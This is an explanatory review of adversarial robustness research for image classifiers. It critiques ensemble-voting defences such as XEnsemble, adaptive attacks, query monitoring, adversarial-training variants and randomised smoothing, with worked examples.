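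Their largest network, for CIFAR-10, had 107,496 units, about a thousand times as many as Carlini's, and the verifier left only 0.31% of the images undecided. But on average fewer than 2% of the units were unstable, and the network classified only 27% of unaltered images correctly, so the result doesn't carry over to accurate networks of the same size. The 2023 study of computational asymmetries computed exact distances on networks with only about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, because solving times rose steeply with size and depth.

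Recent work hasn't removed the need for this computation. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) verifies several images together to save time, but merging their balls can make more units unstable. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes complete verifiers that still split the problem into cases, and faster methods that compute only a lower bound on the margin. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the same choice between approximate bounds and more computation. A large network with few unstable units can be easier to verify than a small one with many, so there is no fixed limit on the size of network that can be verified.

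When finding the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example takes too much computation, researchers can bound it. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that an attack gives an upper bound and a verifier a lower one. For example, an attack might find an adversarial perturbation of size 0.12, and a verifier might rule out any up to 0.09. If another attack then fails at 0.08, there was no adversarial example to find, but if it fails at 0.15, it missed one. A failure at 0.10 could mean either. The gap between the bounds can be wide. On the small, ordinarily trained networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested, the best lower bound in L∞ was less than half the true distance.

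## Defences that rely on disagreement between models or views

An altered image that fools one network may not fool another, and rotating or blurring the image may stop the attack from working. Wei, Liu and colleagues built several defences on this. The defender collects several predictions for the same input, accepts the label that most of them support, and flags the input if they disagree too much.

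### The argument, step by step

In 2018 Wei and colleagues proposed that a prediction service make several versions of every input and accept a label only if most versions lead to it. They also suggested training networks with different settings or software frameworks and letting those networks vote. The argument has four steps:

1. An attack affects different models, and different views of an image, differently.
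2. One altered image will therefore rarely lead all of them to the same wrong label.
3. On unaltered images, accurate models mostly agree, and mild transformations rarely change the label.
4. Disagreement is therefore a sign of an attack, and if a majority remains, its label is probably correct.

The 2018 paper supports this with three observations: successful attacks often need different step sizes, a step size that works on one image may fail on another of the same class, and wrong labels are unevenly distributed. The first two are about differences between images, but a vote is taken over several views of one altered image. That image could keep its wrong label under every rotation, even if the same attack failed on other images of its class.

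The uneven distribution of wrong labels weakens the second step. If all nine wrong digits were equally likely, two networks that independently misclassified an image would choose the same label one time in nine. But in the FGSM tests in Wei's thesis, 57% of the misclassified "9"s became "4"s. Two networks that independently misclassified a "9" in those proportions would choose the same wrong label 39% of the time.

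The 2018 paper reports no test of voting. The group's later work tests it, first with transformed images, then with several models, and finally with both in a system called XEnsemble.

### Voting with transformed images

In 2020 Wei and colleagues presented a team of input transformations as a way to exploit the differences between attack instances. The thesis describes four kinds of transformation:

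- Colour-depth reduction rounds every pixel to one of a few values.
- A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.
- Non-local means replaces each small patch with a weighted average of similar patches nearby.
- Rotation turns the image by up to 12 degrees.

Each of these transformations removes some perturbations and leaves others. One-bit colour reduction makes every MNIST pixel fully black or fully white. Most pixels in a digit are already close to one of these values, so when FGSM raises a black pixel to 0.3, rounding restores it to 0. This transformation alone raised accuracy under FGSM from 54% to 92%. It left accuracy at 0% under the L0 version of Carlini–Wagner, which changes a few pixels almost completely. A 3-by-3 median filter worked better against those isolated changes, with 71% and 59% accuracy for the two target classes, but accuracy under FGSM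 was only 59%.

Rounding can also help an attacker who knows about it, because a change of just over 0.1 makes a grey pixel of 0.6 round to black instead of white.

XEnsemble's input teams combine three transformations. If the three resulting predictions all differ, the system flags the input. If all three agree on a label, it averages their probabilities for that label. If only two agree, it measures the L1 distance between each of those two predictions and the prediction for the untransformed image. This distance is 0 for identical predictions and 2 for certainty in two different classes. If both distances are near 2, the system accepts the new label, on the assumption that the transformations have undone an attack. If both are near 0, it uses the most confident of the three predictions.

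This rule wrongly assumes that any change of label produces a distance above 1. An uncertain prediction can change from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), which reverses the label at a distance of only 0.04. Relying on the most confident answer is also risky, because a Carlini–Wagner attacker can raise the confidence in the wrong class by choosing a larger κ.

Combining transformations didn't always help. On CIFAR-10, the team of transformations repaired or flagged 68% of the altered images on average, while a 2-by-2 median filter alone gave the right label for 71%. On ImageNet, the team reached 80%, compared with 66% for the best single transformation. The 2019 paper by Wei and colleagues on the same defence gives 83.5% for the ImageNet team, but that average seems to count the team's 75% accuracy on unaltered images as an attack result.

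### Voting with several models

The model teams use networks that differ in architecture, training time or the size of their feature maps. Wei had nine extra networks for MNIST, seven for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, in addition to the target model that the defence protects. He chose teams with the kappa statistic, which measures how much two models agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_i \frac{N_{i*}}{N}\cdot\frac{N_{*i}}{N}$$

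Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which the models give the same label, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Of $N$ images, one model gives label $i$ to $N_{i*}$ and the other gives it to $N_{*i}$. If two models agree on 70% of images and would agree on 10% by chance, kappa is 0.67. The thesis's formula for $p_e$ has a minus sign where the two counts should be multiplied. With the minus sign, the terms would always add up to zero, and kappa would equal $p_o$.

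Wei's kappa measurements can't establish that models have different weaknesses, which is what a low kappa is meant to indicate. He used FGSM examples made for the target model. On ImageNet, kappa was below 0.1 between the target and each other network, but 0.72 to 0.81 among the other networks. The target disagreed with the rest because the attack had fooled it and mostly hadn't fooled them. These results don't show whether the other networks would fail together under an attack aimed at all of them.

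XEnsemble combines both kinds of team. In one version, it transforms the image and sends the result to every model. In another, only the target model receives the transformed image, and the other models receive the untransformed one. Running three views through three models takes nine predictions per input instead of one, plus the time for the transformations. Wei gives 0.19 seconds for rotating an image, 6 seconds for a median filter and 59 seconds for non-local means. If these times are per image, non-local means is too slow for a real-time service.

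### What the tests found

The main measure is the defence success rate, the share of altered images that the system either labels correctly or flags. These are averages over the same attacks as in the group's evaluation of 15 attacks, 14 of them on MNIST and 12 on ImageNet:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model, no defence | 12% | 8% | 3% |
| Best other network on its own | 74% | 77% | 89% |
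| Team of transformations | 76% | 68% | 80% |
| Team of models | 79% | 93% | 95% |
| XEnsemble | 93.5% | 96.5% | 94.1% |

XEnsemble's large gain over the undefended target is less informative than its gain over a single other network, because the attacker made every altered image for the target alone. On ImageNet, replacing the target, MobileNet, with Inception-v3 gave the right label for 89% of the images without any voting. XEnsemble added five percentage points, and the model team alone did slightly better than the combined system. The gain from combining was larger on MNIST, where one-bit colour reduction suits the images.

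XEnsemble's successes on ImageNet include both the 76% of altered images it repaired and the 18% it only flagged. In their 2019 paper, Wei and colleagues call detection-only defences unsuitable for applications that can't tolerate interruptions, such as self-driving cars. The same objection applies to the images XEnsemble flags, because an attacker who only wants to stop the system can do so by making the models disagree.

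The thesis also counts alarms on unaltered images as successes. It reports 80.5% accuracy on these images for the ImageNet model team, which is the sum of the 67% that the team labelled correctly and the 13.5% that it flagged. XEnsemble labelled 71% correctly and flagged 18%. The target model alone labelled 69.5% correctly and Inception-v3 labelled 73.5%, so the thesis's claim that the teams are more accurate than every single model depends on counting alarms as correct. An alarm can still be useful on an image that the system would otherwise mislabel, and Wei's figures suggest most of the flagged images were of this kind.

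Wei also gave the CIFAR-10 models images from unrelated datasets, and XEnsemble flagged more than 98% of them. Nobody had optimised these images to make the models agree, so the result supports the idea that networks disagree about inputs unlike their training data. But the reported detection error, which averages the rates of missed images and false alarms, is consistent with that detection rate only if there were no false alarms. Elsewhere in the thesis, however, XEnsemble flags 5.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

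Wei compares XEnsemble with three earlier defences. On CIFAR-10, defensive distillation had a success rate of 73% and adversarial training 59%. Pintor and colleagues attacked a distilled network directly and reduced its accuracy to 1%. A distilled network could reach 73% only if the adversarial images were made for another model, so Wei's ranking measures how well attacks transfer. DEEPSEC made the same mistake. Wei's adversarial training also used only single-step attacks.

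### What the attacker knew

To his credit, Wei also tested attackers who knew more about the defence. They ran Carlini–Wagner attacks against several CIFAR-10 models at once, while the defence used the target and four of the seven other networks:

| Models the attacker knew | How the defence chose its four networks | Repaired or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Target | not specified | 96.2% |
| Target and two others | both known networks and two random ones | 84.2% |
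| Target and four others | four random ones | 71.8% |
| Target and two others | fixed team including both known networks | 60.5% |
| All eight | fixed or random | 0% |

The defence doesn't stop an attacker who knows every model. Choosing the team at random doesn't help, because a perturbation that fools all eight models also fools every team drawn from them.

In the thesis's experiments, attacks on eight models took between 1.1 and 2.4 times as long as the same attacks on the target alone. The thesis describes attacking all the models as significantly slower, but even the slowest attack took about seven and a half minutes per image, which is practical for an attacker working in advance.

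The intermediate results are harder to interpret. Two of the teams contained the same exposed networks, yet the random team did 24 points better than the fixed one. Examples made for the target alone had fooled the remaining networks at similar rates, so the choice of the other networks doesn't obviously explain the gap. For one attack, the thesis also lists an attack success rate of 91% and a defence success rate of 63%, apparently for the same test. Both figures can be right only if images that triggered an alarm count as successes for both the attack and the defence.

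Random selection also gives an attacker a new chance each time they submit the same image. The team of four random networks failed on 28% of images on average. If every submission had the same independent 28% chance of success, an attacker who submitted an image five times would succeed at least once 81% of the time. The true figure depends on how much the chance varies between images, which a test with one submission per image can't measure.

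### From observed to guaranteed disagreement

The best case for voting assumes that models err independently. Suppose three models vote and each errs on 20% of attacked inputs. The probability that at least two of them err is

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

In a two-class task, the majority is therefore wrong on 10.4% of inputs, about half the error rate of a single model. With ten classes, models that err may choose different wrong labels and so trigger an alarm. If each picked one of the nine wrong labels at random, a wrong label would win a majority on 1.3% of inputs. If their errors were as concentrated as those on the misclassified "9"s, the figure would be 4.4%.

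Shared weaknesses reduce the benefit of a majority vote. Suppose each of the three models errs on 20% of inputs in a two-class task. If 10% of inputs fool all three and the models err independently on the rest, the majority is wrong on 13% of inputs.

These calculations describe perturbations that someone chose without regard to the vote. An attacker who knows the defence looks for a perturbation on which the models fail together, which removes the independence. The Carlini–Wagner objective needs only one penalty for each combination of transformation $T_i$ and model $j$:

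$$\min_r \; \|r\|_2^2 + c\sum_{i,j} \max\big(m_j(T_i(x+r)),\, -\kappa\big)$$

Here $m_j$ is the margin of model $j$, and $\kappa$ is again the attack's confidence setting, not the agreement statistic. If a transformation blocks the gradient, as rounding does, the attacker can use BPDA. If the defence draws its team at random, the attacker can average over the draws.

Three small models show how little this may cost. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the changes to two pixels of an image that all three models classify correctly. Their margins are

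$$m_1 = 1 + 5r_1, \qquad m_2 = 1 + 5r_2, \qquad m_3 = 1 + 4r_1 + 3r_2$$

The table gives the margins that five perturbations leave, with zero on the boundary:

| Perturbation | L2 size | Margin of model 1 | Margin of model 2 | Margin of model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For model 1: (−0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| For model 2: (0, −0.2) | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| For model 3: (−0.16, −0.12) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
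| For models 1 and 3: (−0.2, −0.067) | 0.211 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| For all three: (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.283 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

Each attack on a single model fools only that model, so a majority vote of the three models would classify all of these images correctly. A tester who tried only these attacks would report a 100% success rate for the defence. Yet a perturbation only 5% larger fools two of the three models, so the wrong label wins the vote. If all three models must agree, getting a wrong label accepted takes a larger perturbation, with an L2 norm of 0.283, but its L∞ norm is no larger than that of the perturbation for model 1 alone.

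A majority vote of three models is guaranteed to resist attack on an image only if no perturbation within the budget makes two of them give the same wrong label. Testing many attacks on one model can't establish this, even if the other models often disagree with it. The 2018 paper also relies on the claim that targeted attacks don't transfer between networks. That claim fails when the attacker optimises against several networks at once.

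### Adaptive attacks on combined defences

He et al. (2017) tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They examined two defences whose designers had chosen the components to complement each other, and a third that combined three separately developed defences. In every case, an attacker who took the whole combination into account could fool it with small perturbations.

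In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, even though the defences' designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all thirteen. The researchers conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each needs tuning to the defence it targets. The 15 attacks in Wei's main tests were not tuned in this way.

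According to *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), the guidelines from this work greatly reduced the number of weak defences that gain attention. They did not eliminate such defences. In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed "Ensemble everything everywhere", which shows one network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. It withstood strong standard attacks, but later that year Zhang and colleagues found that its randomness and its way of combining predictions masked the gradient. Most of the reported robustness disappeared once they adapted the attack, which showed that the defence had made adversarial examples harder to find but had not removed them.

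In 2025, Carlini and colleagues tested whether attacks on defences can be automated. In their benchmark, AutoAdvExBench, AI agents receive the code of published defences and try to break them. The agents did much better on simplified, exercise-like versions than on the researchers' original code. This somewhat supports the view that adaptive attacks need expert work, but AI agents have improved quickly since then, so the result is a poor guide to what they can do now.

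Rando and colleagues argued in the same year that evaluation is becoming harder as research moves from image classifiers to language models. An image attack has a numerical budget and a clear criterion for success, while researchers often disagree about what counts as a harmful answer from a chatbot. Defences for image classifiers are therefore comparatively easy to evaluate, yet published claims about them have repeatedly failed.

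### Training models to fail differently

The networks in Wei's teams were trained separately and then selected for disagreement. A stronger version of the idea is to train the networks together so that they have different weaknesses.

Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training, by Pang and colleagues, adds a term to the loss that encourages each network to spread probability differently across the wrong classes. For a picture of a dog, one network might then rank "cat" second while another ranks "deer" second, so a small perturbation would lead them to different wrong labels. This addresses the concentrated errors that help a wrong majority to form. But it controls the networks' answers near ordinary images, and an attacker can search for inputs where those answers coincide. In Pintor's tests, the ADP ensemble lost all its accuracy once PGD ran for enough steps.

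DVERGE, from 2020, finds the faint patterns that mislead one member of an ensemble and trains the others not to respond to them, which makes an adversarial example for one member less likely to fool the rest. TRS, from 2021, penalises members whose loss gradients point in similar directions. It also makes each member smoother, so that its gradient changes less from point to point, because networks whose gradients are at right angles at an image can still share adversarial examples a little further away.

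Among the three small models, models 1 and 2 are perfectly smooth and their gradients are exactly at right angles, yet the perturbation (−0.2, −0.2) brings both to the boundary. Compared with models that share a single direction of weakness, right-angled gradients raise the L2 size of a joint attack by a factor of about 1.4 for two models and $\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ models. This gain falls far short of a guarantee, and each extra model adds less than the one before.

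### When consensus is still useful

A defence that fails against a fully informed attacker can still stop attackers who know less. The attacker in Wei's first tests resembles someone who downloads a public network, makes adversarial examples for it and sends them to an unknown service. Voting should catch many of these attempts if the service's models differ from the downloaded one.

Any claim about XEnsemble's success rate must therefore specify the attacker. The ImageNet tests show that XEnsemble repairs or flags 94% of images made for MobileNet by an attacker who ignores the other models. The thesis calls the system "attack-independent", which is true in the sense that it doesn't retrain the target on particular attacks. Its success rate still depends on the attack, and fell from 96% to zero on CIFAR-10 when the attacker included all the models.

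Wei suggests adding new networks to the pool over time, so that an attacker's knowledge is always incomplete. This could help for a while, but examples that fool several known models also tend to fool new ones. When the L0 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack was run on the target network alone, aiming for the most likely wrong class, its examples fooled three of the other CIFAR-10 networks 24% to 30% of the time. When the attack also covered four more networks, its examples fooled the same three, which it still left out, 64% to 71% of the time.

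### The time-out alarm and query histories

In the 2018 paper, Wei and colleagues also proposed that a service learn how long each type of prediction normally takes and raise an alarm when one takes much longer, since an iterative attack needs many steps. They expected this to work best against difficult attacks, which need the most iterations, but did not report testing it.

The proposal makes sense in the paper's scenario, where a user sends an image to the service and an attacker intercepts the result. The attacker then alters the image repeatedly until the label changes, while the user waits. On the group's 2018 hardware, the saliency-map attack would delay the answer by several seconds, but FGSM would delay it by only about half a second, which ordinary network delays could hide.

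Most attackers can avoid causing a delay. An attacker with a copy of the model, or with a substitute, can compute the perturbation beforehand and submit only the finished image. A standard network performs the same calculations whatever the pixel values, so its prediction takes no longer than usual. An alarm triggered by slow responses also fails if the attacker needs the service's answers during the search. HopSkipJump may send 25,000 images, but the service answers each one in the usual time.

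Query attacks such as ZOO and the Boundary Attack send an unusual sequence of queries, with long runs of nearly identical images. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed in 2019 that a service store each customer's recent queries and raise an alarm when too many are nearly alike. Unlike the time-out, this alarm responds to something a query attack needs, because the attack gets its information from small differences between similar images.

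A service that monitors queries has to store its customers' images, or compressed fingerprints of them, and it may flag harmless customers who send near-duplicates, such as successive frames of a video. An attacker can divide the queries among many accounts, and a pure transfer attack leaves no query history to check. Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that query attacks can defeat several published monitoring systems by choosing steps that keep successive images just different enough to escape the similarity check. When monitoring works, it forces the attacker to take larger or less informative steps, which raises the number of queries but doesn't change the model's decision boundary.

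## Training and certification input by input

Voting between networks does not move the individual networks' decision boundaries. Adversarial training moves the boundary by changing the weights, which can increase an input's minimum adversarial distance. Certification computes a distance for each input within which no perturbation changes the label.

### A minimum over weights, a maximum over perturbations

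*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry and colleagues, 2017) treats adversarial training as two nested problems. With $w$ for the network's weights, they are

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|r_i\| \leq \varepsilon} L(x_i + r_i,\, y_i;\, w)$$

The inner maximum is a fixed-budget attack on each training image, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images. For each batch, the trainer runs PGD to alter the images, computes the gradient of the loss on them with respect to the weights, and moves the weights in the opposite direction.

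Such a step might not lower the worst-case loss, because new weights can make a different perturbation the worst one. Madry's group cites Danskin's theorem, which guarantees that the step goes in a useful direction if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Suppose an attacker has only two perturbations, with losses of $2 - w$ and $1 + w$. At $w = 0$ the first is worse, and raising $w$ to 0.5 reduces the worst-case loss from 2 to 1.5, where the two losses are equal. If the attack had found only the second perturbation, the trainer would have lowered $w$ and raised the worst-case loss. Training with a weak attack can therefore produce a network that resists only that attack.

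The inner attack also requires a lot of compute. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training iteration with ten PGD steps per image takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

### One budget for every image

Suppose a model has to separate dark from light paint samples by brightness. The dark samples have brightness 0.10 and 0.46, and the light ones 0.54 and 0.90. A boundary at 0.50 labels all four correctly, and their distances from it are 0.40, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.40.

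Training with a budget of 0.1 requires the model to call everything up to 0.56 dark and everything from 0.44 light, which is impossible. The same budget is only a quarter of what the model could withstand at the two outer samples. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem on CIFAR-10, where a budget of 8/255 is too large for some images and needlessly small for others.

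A fixed budget may be one reason adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust networks were 7.6 percentage points less accurate for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, and 17.5 points less for CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one.

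Limited capacity may be another reason. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, found that networks large enough to fit every ordinary training image couldn't fit the adversarial ones within 100 passes through the data. With a budget of 16/255, a ResNet-18 could barely fit even the unaltered images.

### Adapting the budget to the image

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) drops the fixed budget and directly increases each image's distance to the boundary. The paper calls this distance the margin, a term that elsewhere means a difference of logits. Its method, max-margin adversarial training (MMA), finds the smallest perturbation that fools the network on an image, then lowers the loss at that point, which pushes the boundary away from the image. In the earlier two-pixel model, raising the constant from −2.6 to −2.5 increases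 the example image's L2 distance to the boundary from 0.40 to 0.42. The same change brings the boundary closer to images of the other class, so training has to balance the two effects.

MMA has a robust accuracy of 41.44% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the lowest of the 75 defended networks in RobustBench's downloadable collection. This is partly because Ding and colleagues used a fairly small network. Robust accuracy may also be a poor measure of the method, because it counts only images whose distance exceeds one budget. Two images at distances of 4/255 and 14/255 have the same average distance as two at 9/255, but only one of the first pair is robust at 8/255.

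Balaji and colleagues keep a separate budget for each training image. The budget grows while the network withstands the attack and shrinks when it doesn't. In the paint example, the outer samples would end with budgets near 0.40 and the inner ones near 0.04. Balaji and colleagues report a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than standard adversarial training. RobustBench's collection doesn't include their network, so it has no figure to compare with the others.

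Friendly adversarial training, published by Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues in 2020, keeps the budget but trains on a milder perturbation. Among the perturbations that fool the network, it looks for the one with the lowest loss:

$$\min_{\|r\| \leq \varepsilon} L(x+r, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(x+r, y) - \min_k L(x+r, k) \geq \rho$$

With cross-entropy and $\rho = 0.1$, the condition requires the wrong class to have at least 1.105 times the probability of the true class. In practice, the trainer stops PGD as soon as the predicted label changes, or a few steps later. For the paint sample at 0.46, standard training would use a brightness of 0.56, while friendly training would use one just above 0.50.

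Friendly training improves accuracy on unaltered images but reduces robustness. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that it raised clean accuracy from 86.9% to 89.2%. It lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points under PGD with 20 steps, but by 5.1 points under PGD+, which uses five random starts of 40 steps each. The larger drop is consistent with the AutoAttack accuracies in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024), which are 46.3% for standard training and 43.1% for friendly training, although these two figures come from different studies.

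### Geometry-aware reweighting

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) gives images near the decision boundary more influence by multiplying their loss by a larger weight. Balaji's method and friendly training instead use weaker attacks on these images. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue that a network with limited capacity should use that capacity where the boundary needs adjusting. As training goes on, more images withstand the attack, and their combined loss can outweigh that of the few that still fail.

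GAIRAT estimates an image's distance from the boundary by $\kappa$, the number of PGD steps before the network makes a mistake. With at most $K$ steps, one version of the weight is

$$\omega = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

The setting $\lambda$ shifts the point at which the weight drops. For $\lambda = 0$ and $K = 10$, an image that fails after three steps has a weight of 0.98, and one that fails after seven has a weight of 0.02. An image the network already gets wrong has about 22,000 times the weight of one that withstands all ten steps.

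The step count is a crude measure of distance. With steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, PGD can reach the edge of the ball in four steps, so counts from five to ten reflect a longer search inside the ball rather than a greater distance.

The reported gains were large. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031, the final GAIRAT network was 7 points more accurate than standard adversarial training under 20-step PGD and 4.2 points more accurate under PGD+. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, then changed one detail of the attack. They multiplied the logits by 10 before the softmax, which leaves every label the same but changes the gradient that PGD follows. The table gives accuracies in percent:

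| Training | Unaltered | PGD-20 | PGD+ | PGD-20, logits × 10 | PGD+, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.62 | 46.73 | 46.08 | 52.61 | 49.96 |
| Friendly | 88.18 | 46.79 | 45.80 | 68.63 | 69.30 |
| GAIRAT | 85.49 | 53.76 | 50.32 | 43.89 | 43.27 |

Scaling made the attack weaker against the first two networks and much stronger against GAIRAT. If we take the lowest figure in each network's row, GAIRAT comes last, nearly 3 points behind standard training. Hitaj and colleagues call the effect a subtle form of gradient masking. Running PGD for 200 small steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so more computation alone wouldn't have exposed the masking.

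A likely explanation is that the gradient of the cross-entropy weights every wrong class by its probability. Suppose the true class has a logit of 1.0, the strongest rival 0.9 and eight other classes 0.5. The strongest rival gets only 16% of the weight. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises its share to 87%, so the attack concentrates on the class most likely to overtake the true one. GAIRAT gives most images very small weights, which could plausibly leave the network with close logits like these.

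RobustBench gives a fairer estimate of what the reweighting adds. It lists a GAIRAT network with a robust accuracy of 59.64% and a network of the same architecture by Carmon and colleagues with 59.53%, a difference of 11 images in 10,000.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues concede that GAIRAT doesn't resist all attacks equally well, and argue that nobody can expect training against one attack to stop every other. That argument would make sense for an attack in a different norm, but PGD and its rescaled version search the same ball. Each image that only the rescaled version breaks therefore had an adversarial example in that ball that PGD missed.

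### Some classes gain less than others

Average robust accuracy also hides differences between classes. Xu and colleagues reported in 2021 that a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 correctly labelled 93% of unaltered car images and 67% of those attacked with an L∞ budget of 8/255. For cats, the figures were 65% and 17%. The attack therefore caused the model to mislabel about 28% of the car images it had originally labelled correctly, and about 74% of the cat images.

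Ordinary training produced much smaller differences between classes than adversarial training did. The proposed explanation uses two classes whose examples follow bell curves of different widths. In this setting, adversarial training shifts the boundary in favour of the class that is easier to separate, which increases errors on the harder class.

Xu and colleagues want to raise the robustness of the weakest class. Their method, fair robust learning, measures the error of each class during training and gives the worst classes more weight or a larger perturbation budget. Balaji's method, which aims to recover clean accuracy, would instead give a hard image a smaller budget. The average reported for either method would be of little use to someone who cares about one class, such as cats.

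### Several norms at once

A network trained against L∞ perturbations can still fail under L1 or L2 ones. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) studied two ways of training against several norms. One trains on whichever norm's perturbation gives the highest loss for an image, and the other averages the losses over all the norms. The first replaces the inner maximum with

$$\max_{p \in \{1,\, 2,\, \infty\}} \;\; \max_{\|r\|_p \leq \varepsilon_p} L(x+r,\, y;\, w)$$

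They proved that making a model more resistant to attacks under one norm can make it less resistant to attacks under another. In a simplified version of their example, each input has one strong feature with the value 1 and 100 weak features with the value 0.05. These values are positive for one class and negative for the other. The model adds up the weak features, which total 5 for the positive class, and adds $a$ times the strong feature.

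An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.1 can turn every weak feature from 0.05 to −0.05 but can only lower the strong one to 0.9. The score becomes $0.9a - 5$, which is positive only if $a$ is above 5.56. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn the strong feature from 1 to −1. The score becomes $5 - a$, which is positive only if $a$ is below 5. No value of $a$ meets both conditions, so the model can resist either attacker alone but not both.

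On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh's training against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks reached a robust accuracy of only about 50%, partly because of gradient masking. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) merged the three attacks into one, which at every step tries the best move for each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. On CIFAR-10, with fairly small budgets of 0.03 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, their network correctly labelled 47.0% of images under all three kinds of attack, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods.

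Adversarial training can lose all its benefit when images are changed in ways that no norm describes well. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues report in *RobustBench* that an ordinary network correctly labelled 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly labelled between 22% and 39%. Adversarial training still helps on average across all the types of corruption they use.

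### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training gives no proof that any particular image is safe. Randomised smoothing does, and it works with any classifier $f$. It adds Gaussian noise $\eta$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each pixel value, many times over and returns the most frequent label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_k \; P\big(f(x + \eta) = k\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

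Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier $g$ keeps its label for every perturbation with an L2 size below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}) - \Phi^{-1}(\overline{p_B})\Big)$$

Here $\underline{p_A}$ is a lower bound on the probability of the top class under noise, $\overline{p_B}$ is an upper bound for the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The runner-up's probability is at most $1 - \underline{p_A}$, and using that value for $\overline{p_B}$ simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a lower bound of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and a lower bound of 0.99 gives 1.16. If the lower bound is 0.5 or less, the method abstains.

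The proof considers the worst classifier that is consistent with the measured probability. A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy images, and the shift does most damage when a flat boundary lies directly across its path. For such a boundary, a perturbation of size $s$ lowers the top class's probability from $p$ to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - s/\sigma\big)$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, a perturbation of size 0.3 lowers the top class's probability to 75%, and one of size 0.64 lowers it to 50%. For any other boundary, the probability falls no faster.

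Nobody can compute the probability exactly for a deep network, so the certifier estimates it by sampling. In the usual procedure, a small sample identifies the top class, and a larger one gives a lower bound on that class's probability with 99.9% confidence. If 1,000 noisy copies of the input all get the same label, the bound is 0.9931, and the radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ can't exceed 1.23. With 100,000 copies, the radius can reach 1.91, but each certificate then takes 100,000 predictions.

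More noise increases the radius at a given probability but also makes the images harder to recognise. Carlini and colleagues therefore pass the noisy images through a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, before giving them to an ordinary classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points out that the diffusion model misjudges the added noise, so the classifier receives images that differ from those in its training data. The paper's method trains the classifier to handle these images.

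*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested a majority vote over five denoised versions of each noisy copy. This raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. Voting helps most on images that the classifier usually gets right. If a single version is right 80% of the time, a majority of five independent versions is right 94% of the time, and the certified radius at $\sigma = 1$ nearly doubles, from 0.84 to 1.57. In a two-class task where a single version is right only 40% of the time, the vote lowers this to 32%. The tests measured certified accuracy on 250 ImageNet photographs, so a result of 70% has a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points.

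### What a certificate leaves out

The radius applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network without noise. It guarantees only that the predicted label stays the same, so a misclassified image can have a large radius. Certified accuracy therefore counts only correctly classified images whose radius reaches the budget. At 99.9% confidence per image, up to ten certificates in 10,000 may be wrong on average.

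An L2 radius also gives little protection against L∞ changes. On a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.64 covers every L∞ change up to 0.64/√3072, or about 3/255. On a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers only 0.4/255, less than the smallest possible change to an 8-bit pixel value. Rotations and patches usually fall outside the radius too. No formula can determine whether a person would still give the image the same label.

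An image without a certificate may still be robust. The sample may have been too small, or the boundary may be less harmful than the flat one the proof assumes.

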